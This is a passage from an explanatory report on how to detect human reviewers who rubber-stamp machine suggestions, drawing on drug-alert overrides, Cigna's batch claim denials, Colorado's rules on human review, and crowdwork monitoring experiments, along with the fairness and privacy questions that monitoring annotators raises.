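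If 87 percent of the 4.2 million overrides in the Saudi data were appropriate, roughly 570,000 were mistakes. Doctors heeded about 215,000 alerts. Even if they were right to heed every one, they overrode about 73 percent of the alerts that deserved a response. If only 59 percent of overrides were appropriate, as in the pilot, that figure would be 89 percent. Doctors can therefore miss most of the alerts that deserve a response even when most of their overrides are appropriate. Both estimates are imprecise, because the number of mistakes depends mainly on how the pharmacists judged a few dozen overrides.

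The reasons doctors entered for overriding alerts suggest that many were just trying to get past the screen. In 38 percent of overrides, the log recorded that no reason had been selected. Doctors typed an explanation in fewer than one override in 200, and 68 percent of those explanations were meaningless, such as a single letter or "CCCC". The overrides may still have been correct. A project that asks annotators to justify their acceptances should expect some to enter meaningless reasons too.

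Doctors often override less intrusive alerts too. *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate* (Cha, Jung and colleagues, 2020) followed 993 doctors at a Seoul hospital where warnings appeared as a line of text beside the prescription, with no pop-up to close. Doctors overrode 61.9 percent of 2.7 million alerts, toward the low end of the 49 to 94 percent range in earlier reports. But the rate began to climb more steeply after about a year, and the average doctor's rate was 4.9 percentage points higher in the last six months than in the first twelve.

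The rise was larger among doctors who received more alerts, as one would expect from fatigue, but it could also mean that doctors had learned which alerts were useless. Cha and colleagues did not judge whether the overrides were appropriate, though they note that reviews of patients' charts often find that overrides are. Their log also can't distinguish doctors who considered a warning from those who never saw it, because leaving the prescription unchanged counted as an override.

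### Insurance denials signed in batches

The best-known accusation of rubber-stamping based on a time log concerns the American health insurer Cigna. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a Cigna system called PxDx, in which software compares the test or treatment on a claim with the patient's diagnosis. If the pair isn't on Cigna's list of accepted combinations, the claim goes to a company doctor for denial. According to internal documents, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

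Cigna's doctors signed denials in batches, so the average of 1.2 seconds per claim doesn't show how long a doctor spent on any one claim. One former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that submitting 50 denials took ten seconds, or 0.2 seconds each. At the average rate, a batch of 50 would take a minute, and a doctor may have divided that minute very unevenly between the claims.

But even a batch average limits how much reviewing the doctors can have done. At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 claims take 100 hours for all the doctors together. If that is all the time they spent, no more than 12 percent of the claims can have received ten seconds or more, even if the rest received none. Cigna's internal dashboards listed four minutes for deciding whether to approve care in advance, according to a later article reposted by PNHP, a physicians' group. At most one PxDx denial in 200 can have received that much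 time. Advance approvals are usually more complicated, so the comparison shows only that these denials weren't getting a review of that kind.

The calculation assumes that the recorded time includes all of the doctors' work on these claims. Counting denials avoids that assumption. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in two months. Even if this person had worked on nothing else for 40 eight-hour days, they would have had less than ten seconds per claim, too little time for anyone to read the patient's records.

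Former employees gave more direct evidence, telling ProPublica that the doctors didn't see any patient records. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team created the system, said no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims. The times support these accounts but would have been much harder to interpret without them.

Cigna disputed the report, calling the coverage "biased and incomplete" and denying that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. Cigna (2023) stated that PxDx uses simple code matching rather than artificial intelligence, and that the review takes place after treatment, so patients aren't denied care. In another statement, Cigna said it uses the process for about 50 low-cost procedures, automatically pays 94 percent of the claims involved, and has medical directors review the ones whose codes don't match.

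The 94 percent figure is not evidence against the accusation, because doctors take no part in automatic payments. The relevant figure is how many proposed denials the doctors overturned, which neither Cigna's statements nor ProPublica's report gives. Whether the software counts as artificial intelligence doesn't matter here, because a person can rubber-stamp the output of a lookup table as easily as that of a language model.

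Cigna's better argument is that these claims need little judgment. If the policy covers a test only for certain diagnoses and the claim lists a different one, opening the patient's file may seem pointless. The treating physician can also correct the code and resubmit the claim. On this view, denying 50 such claims at once is one decision about a rule. But then the Cigna doctor's signature adds nothing to the software's decision, even though many states require a doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds.

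The rule could also be wrong for a particular patient. Cigna refused to pay for a $350 vitamin D test for Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, although the test had found a deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, and an outside reviewer overturned it seven months after the test. One case isn't enough to estimate an error rate, and successful appeals would be a poor basis for one because Cigna expected only 5 percent of people to appeal.

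In 2023, two Cigna members, Suzanne Kisting-Leung and Ayesha Smiley, filed a complaint in a federal court in California. They argued that the system violated the state's requirement for a "thorough, fair, and objective" review, as The Hospitalist reported. The complaint also gives the average of 1.2 seconds, which is probably ProPublica's figure rather than a second measurement. Because the complaint is an allegation, it adds no independent evidence about how the doctors worked.

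### What Colorado accepts as evidence of human review

On November 19, 2026, Colorado's attorney general adopted rules for automated systems used in important decisions such as hiring. The rules begin to specify what a company must show if it says that a person, not a machine, made a decision. If a system scores or ranks someone and the decision-maker sees the result, the state presumes that the result influenced the decision (Staney, 2026, *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, quoting the adopted text).

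A company can rebut this with evidence about the person who decided:

- They independently reviewed substantial information other than the machine's output.
- They had the time reasonably necessary to do so.
- They had the authority and the expertise to conduct their own review.

Evidence that one of the company's decisions departed from the machine's output also counts. The underlying law separately gives people a right to human review of some unfavorable decisions. According to the law firm Lathrop GPM's *Colorado enacts new law regulating automated decision making technology*, the reviewer must consider relevant primary evidence and not default to the system's output.

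The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but Staney reports that a court order has paused enforcement while a judge considers a challenge by the AI company xAI. Nobody yet knows how much evidence the state would demand in practice.

Some of this evidence could come from the same logs that annotation projects keep, such as on-focus time and records of opened documents. Disagreement with the machine is the weakest evidence, because even random rejections would count as disagreement, and reviewers who know this have a reason to reject some suggestions at random.

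## How annotators respond to monitoring

Annotators who learn that a project monitors their acceptance rates and times may start to check suggestions more carefully. But some may change only what the project measures, for example by taking longer over items they still don't read, and others may leave. A time log can look the same in all of these cases.

Suppose eight annotators in a team of ten spend 12 seconds on each item and accept 20 percent of the wrong suggestions. The other two rubber-stamp, spending two seconds on each item and accepting every wrong suggestion. The project then announces that it will monitor times.

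| What the two rubber-stampers do | Annotators | Average time | Average wrong-acceptance rate *u* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on as before | 10 | 10 seconds | 0.36 |
| Start checking like the others | 10 | 12 seconds | 0.20 |
| Take longer without checking | 10 | 12 seconds | 0.36 |
| Leave | 8 | 12 seconds | 0.20 |

The average time rises to 12 seconds whether the two annotators improve, stall or leave. Gold items with wrong suggestions would reveal stalling, because *u* stays at 0.36 when the two stall. To tell improvement from departure, the project also has to follow the same people over time, because the eight who remain after a departure have the same averages as a team of ten in which the two improved.

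### A stricter threshold

*A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016) provides the best evidence that annotators leave when monitored. Workers on Mechanical Turk saw part of an image with a phrase such as "the zebras have stripes" and judged whether the phrase was correct, which is much like reviewing a suggested label. Each task contained 58 questions, including three gold items. A worker's rating was the share of their last 30 gold items they answered correctly, and the researchers could reject work from anyone whose rating fell below a threshold.

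The researchers randomly set this threshold at 96 or 70 percent. Some workers could see their rating and the threshold, while others learned only whether each task had passed.

| | 96 percent, visible | 96 percent, hidden | 70 percent, visible | 70 percent, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 95.2 percent | 94.2 percent | 93.6 percent | 93.3 percent |
| Workers who completed a task | 267 | 267 | 300 | 300 |
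| Tasks completed | 2,702 | 2,630 | 3,209 | 3,125 |

Neither the threshold nor its visibility had a significant effect on accuracy. But 200 of the 267 workers with the strict, visible threshold stopped once their rating fell below it. This group still completed about as many tasks as the group with the strict, hidden threshold, so a few persistent workers must have made up for those who left.

The experiment is weaker evidence about whether people can be more careful. Workers in a pilot already averaged 94 percent accuracy, which left little room for improvement. The gold items were also easy, such as "a very tall sailboat" beside a picture of a woman in a white dress. Items like this would catch people who didn't look at the image, but not people who accepted plausible errors.

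The ratings of some workers who could see the lenient threshold fell below 70 percent and later rose above 96 percent. This seems to conflict with Hata and colleagues' conclusion that workers don't adapt. But if a new worker's rating counted only the gold items seen so far, one mistake in the first three would have lowered it to 67 percent, so many of the recoveries may reflect early bad luck.

In a separate dataset, workers' accuracy on their first five tasks predicted their accuracy at the end of their time on the job with an average error of 3.4 percentage points. Hata and colleagues suggest that projects could therefore give proven workers fewer gold items. Stopping the tests altogether would be risky with machine suggestions, because workers may start accepting them out of habit later. In Anthropic's test of coding-agent users, people refused a dangerous command much less often after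 50 prompts than early in a session.

### Feedback during the work

Hettiachchi and colleagues tested monitoring that also helps the worker. Crowd workers drew boxes around the faces in photographs, each containing 1 to 14 faces. In some versions of the job, certain photographs were *visible gold*, meaning that right after workers submitted an answer, the screen showed how many faces they had missed and the correct boxes beside their own.

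The researchers compared this with several standard ways of improving crowd work. They measured how closely the workers' boxes overlapped with the correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 100, and counted a missed face as zero.

| Method | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Ordinary task | 73.7 |
| Visible gold at regular intervals | 75.5 |
| Visible gold with a running score, bonuses and blocking | 79.3 |
| Pay in proportion to the number of faces | 69.1 |
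| Low base pay plus a bonus for each correct face | 59.5 |
| Workers mark the faces first, then others draw a few boxes each | 71.7 |
| Several workers add to the same photograph in turn | 55.6 |

Only visible gold produced better results than the ordinary task. Workers who received this feedback at regular intervals also took 14 seconds less per photograph on average, so anyone judging care by time alone would have concluded that the feedback made them careless.

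In a further comparison, some workers received a warning that poor results could exclude them from future tasks, and others a bonus for good results. The two incentives did not differ significantly. (The bonus in Beck and colleagues' emissions experiment had no meaningful effect either.)

The higher scores could reflect greater care, better understanding of the task, or a change in who was doing the work. Many workers left the visible-gold versions after a few photographs, which the researchers welcomed as a sign that the quality checks had deterred some of them. The best-performing version also blocked people who kept failing the checks.

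Quality held steady when gold items continued throughout the job, but it declined over time in the ordinary task and when all the gold items came at the beginning, so learning at the start is probably not the whole explanation. Regular feedback may have kept people attentive, but quality could also have held steady because weaker workers kept leaving. Separating these explanations would require comparing the same workers' early and late results.

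### Accountability for decisions

People may also check more if they expect to answer for their decisions. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, summarize flight-simulator research on this, including the accountability experiments of Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000). Participants who were responsible for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions checked the automated advice more and made better decisions. A time quota differs because it makes people answer for their speed.

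Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in *Automation Bias* that making professional pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance in simulated flights. But pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. This doesn't show that feeling accountable caused the checking, because careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable.

Kupfer and colleagues then tested accountability with AI advice. They asked 93 people, mostly students, to choose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs, each time with help from an AI assessment that contained three planted errors. One group received only basic instructions, and another also read a warning that the system could make errors. The researchers told a third group that European data protection law made them responsible for the decision, that they had to verify the assessment, and that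 they would later answer questions about their reasoning.

| | Basic instructions | Warning about errors | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detail pages opened, first job | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Detail pages opened, second job | 8.4 | 14.8 | 9.9 |
| Suitable applicants chosen out of five, first job | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Suitable applicants chosen out of five, second job | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |

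The responsibility group reported feeling more responsible but did not check significantly more than the group given basic instructions. The warning increased some measures of checking, including the number of detail pages opened for the first job. Neither instruction led to significantly better choices.

Responsibility may still have a modest benefit. For the first job, the 95 percent interval for its effect runs from about four fewer detail pages to eight more. Choosing applicants was also too easy to show much improvement, since all the groups averaged more than four out of five.

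Kupfer and colleagues suggest that accountability works when people answer for how they decide rather than for the outcome. This doesn't fully explain the conflicting results, because accuracy is an outcome and accountability for it helped in the earlier experiments. They also suggest that everyone in an experiment expects some evaluation, so the group with basic instructions may already have felt accountable. Annotators who know that a project reviews their work may already feel accountable too, so a further reminder might add little.

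*Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, an ongoing registered experiment due to end in December 2027, varies people's accountability for an AI tool's errors separately from their trust in it.

Monitoring might even make people accept more of a machine's errors, if they worry about having to defend a disagreement with it. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (2023), Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues had radiologists decide whether patients needed a follow-up scan after a chest X-ray. The radiologists read the same 90 images several times, first without AI and then with simulated AI results, some of which were wrong. The researchers told them before one session that the AI's results would stay on file, and before another that the results would not be kept.

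On eight images, the AI wrongly reported an abnormality. The radiologists recommended unnecessary scans in 51.4 percent of these cases without the AI, 80.5 percent when they thought its results would not be kept, and 86.0 percent when they thought the results would stay on file. Bernstein and colleagues suspect that radiologists feel safer agreeing with the AI when its results are on record.

The effect of the record was statistically significant but is still uncertain. The analysis covered only five radiologists, so each percentage describes 40 decisions, and the difference between 80.5 and 86.0 percent is about two decisions. But annotation logs also record disagreement, so a project should tell annotators that rejecting suggestions won't by itself count against them.

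Kupfer and colleagues recommend monitoring people by planting errors in an AI system's advice and pointing out the ones they miss, which combines accountability with feedback. They cite earlier studies in which people who had experienced a system's failures during training relied on it less afterwards. For annotators, this would mean attaching wrong suggestions to visible gold items and telling annotators when they accept one. The approach is promising, but the face-drawing experiment did not test it directly because its workers saw no suggestions.

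### Workers' accounts of timers and activity scores

Brad Salomons did paid AI training work online from late 2025, mainly matching images and writing prompts. The job required software that tracked working time and calculated a productivity score. *digital boss* (Salomons, 2026) reports that the score counted mouse movement as a sign of work, and that anyone who fell below 65 percent risked restricted access to tasks.

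Much of the work involved reading or watching videos, during which a careful person might not touch the mouse for some time. Salomons began moving the mouse just to protect the score, and stopped taking such tasks. Both responses changed what the software measured without improving the work. Avoiding these tasks could also leave a project with fewer careful readers for the work that most needs them.

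Individual tasks had timers too. In a later post, Salomons recalls that the system reassigned tasks that took too long and calculated performance from the time spent. Salomons was quick with computers but still had to rush work that needed accuracy. A worker under such rules faces contradictory demands if the project also treats short times as a sign of rubber-stamping.

This is one person's account of one platform, so it can't show how common these practices are. But the complaints are not unusual. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on American data workers by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, covers time pressure, unclear evaluation metrics, unpaid training and loss of access to work.

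Fear of rejection can also affect how people work. Hata and colleagues describe crowd workers as risk-averse about their approval rates. The researchers' own tasks were open only to workers with a rate of at least 95 percent, so a rejection can reduce a worker's access to future tasks as well as forfeit the payment for the rejected one.

### Why signals lose value as targets

Time, activity and edit counts are indirect signs of checking, and annotators can change all of them without checking anything. Once pay depends on these numbers, they become less informative. A long dwell time may mean that an annotator was reading carefully or that they knew the project flags short times.

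Setting a target acceptance rate can damage the data, because annotators can meet it without checking the suggestions. Suppose a model is right on 90 percent of yes-or-no items and managers require an acceptance rate near 90 percent. An annotator who used to accept everything can comply by rejecting a random tenth of the suggestions, which lowers the share of correct labels from 90 to 82 percent.

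Annotators can meet an accuracy target without producing useful work. In the image-description data that Hata and colleagues studied, about 7 percent of long-term workers wrote repetitive phrases that would fit almost any picture. The phrases were true, so they passed an accuracy check, but they gave a model little information about the particular image. The percentage depends on the researchers' cutoff for repetitiveness.

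Telling right suggestions from wrong ones is much harder to imitate. Suppose a project uses 20 new gold items, ten with right suggestions and ten with wrong ones. An annotator who decides without reading will get ten items correct on average, whatever share they accept, and will get at least 16 correct less than 1 percent of the time. A careful annotator who accepts 95 percent of the right suggestions and 20 percent of the wrong ones will get at least 16 correct about 91 percent of the time.

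These figures rest on the assumption that annotators can't tell which items are gold, but workers can learn to recognize a small set. In the experiment by Checco and colleagues, workers who knew which items were likely to be gold spent more time on them but did not neglect the rest, and the overall quality of their work rose. Recognizing gold items can still make gold scores misleading, because people who take extra care over those items will probably be less accurate on the others than on the gold ones.

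Projects therefore need a regular supply of new gold items. Hata and colleagues prepared 11,290 for their experiment. A project can add items from each new audit of the model's errors, which also keeps the items similar to the mistakes annotators currently see.

### What to tell annotators

A project can disclose that it monitors annotators without publishing every rule. Disclosure is fairer to annotators, whose work and pay are at stake, and it may also improve the data. Hettiachchi and colleagues argue that visible gold questions show workers what accuracy the project expects and help them correct specific mistakes. Workers can also report a faulty answer key, but only if they learn which items were tests. Such reports would be especially useful on subjects where experts disagree, such as the knee X-rays that a medical panel often found indeterminate.

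Exact cutoffs may be worth withholding because annotators can aim for them. Someone who knows the minimum time can meet it without reading anything. Revealing a gold item also makes it unreliable for checking anyone who might have heard about it. In the experiment by Hata and colleagues, the visible threshold did not reduce accuracy, but combining a strict threshold with a visible rating led many people to quit.

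But complete secrecy makes it hard for people to correct their work or challenge a penalty. A reasonable compromise is to tell annotators in advance:

- what the software records, why, and who can see it
- that some items have known answers and some of their suggestions are deliberately wrong
- what can happen after a flag, and how to contest it

The project can keep the numerical cutoffs private and reveal which items are gold only after the annotator has answered. When it flags someone, it should show them the decisions and times that led to the flag.

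Telling annotators that some suggestions are wrong could encourage them to check, as the warning about errors did in the hiring experiment, but it could also make them reject more correct suggestions. The project should therefore track both the rate at which annotators accept correct suggestions, *s*, and the rate at which they accept wrong ones, *u*. If *u* falls and *s* stays high, annotators have become better at finding errors. If both fall by the same amount, annotators are only rejecting more suggestions.

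### Wrongful penalties

Strict rules can punish people for ordinary mistakes. The 96 percent threshold in Hata and colleagues' experiment allowed only one error in 30 gold items, and the median worker in their pilot was right 95.5 percent of the time. If errors are independent, a worker with that accuracy would make at least two mistakes, and so miss the threshold, about 39 percent of the time.

The researchers reduced this risk by accepting any task in which the worker got all three current gold items right, even if their rating was too low. With this exception, the same worker would have had about 9 percent of their tasks rejected. A project gives up little by offering a second chance like this, and it can spare many competent people a penalty. But workers who could see their rating may have left before benefiting from it.

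Rules that flag increases in speed can penalize annotators for gaining experience. In one of the datasets that Hata and colleagues examined, long-term workers went from 4.5 seconds per judgment to under 3.4, while their agreement with the majority stayed at 88 or 89 percent. A rule that treats any large increase in speed as carelessness would have flagged many of them.

A project should not automatically withhold an annotator's pay or block them based on these signals. During the staged review, it can pause new assignments while still paying for completed work. It should also count the flags it later withdraws, by queue and rule type. If annotators successfully contest most of the flags from a time rule, the rule is faulty.

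### Privacy and consent

Detecting rubber-stamping requires much less data than many monitoring programs collect. An annotation tool can record decisions, times and whether its own window is active without capturing the rest of the screen or using the camera. Detailed mouse logs are more intrusive because they can identify people even without names. A project that needs only how long the tool's window was active can compute that time and then delete the underlying events.

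If an outside company does the monitoring, it may also share annotators' data with other companies. Fortune's *Your boss's monitoring app didn't just watch you* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes research on nine worker-monitoring platforms. The researchers logged 121 instances in which these platforms sent workers' data to other companies, including Meta. Annotators who agree to an employer's quality checks have not necessarily agreed to this sharing.

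European regulators may soon have to decide how much monitoring of AI training work is lawful. On October 27, 2026, the privacy group noyb filed five complaints in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria about Outlier, a platform owned by the data company Scale AI. According to *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026), the complaints challenge the amount of information Outlier collects about its workers and its legal basis for collecting it. Scale rejected the allegations the next day, saying it discloses its practices and contributors agree to them. Regulators have not found any wrongdoing.

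Scale's answer raises the question of whether workers can freely agree to monitoring. Under EU data protection law, consent is valid only if people give it freely, which is doubtful when refusing means losing the work. Employers can sometimes rely on other legal grounds, but they must then show that the monitoring is necessary for its purpose. That is easier to argue for a few gold items and a record of times within the annotation tool than for continuous recording of a worker's screen.
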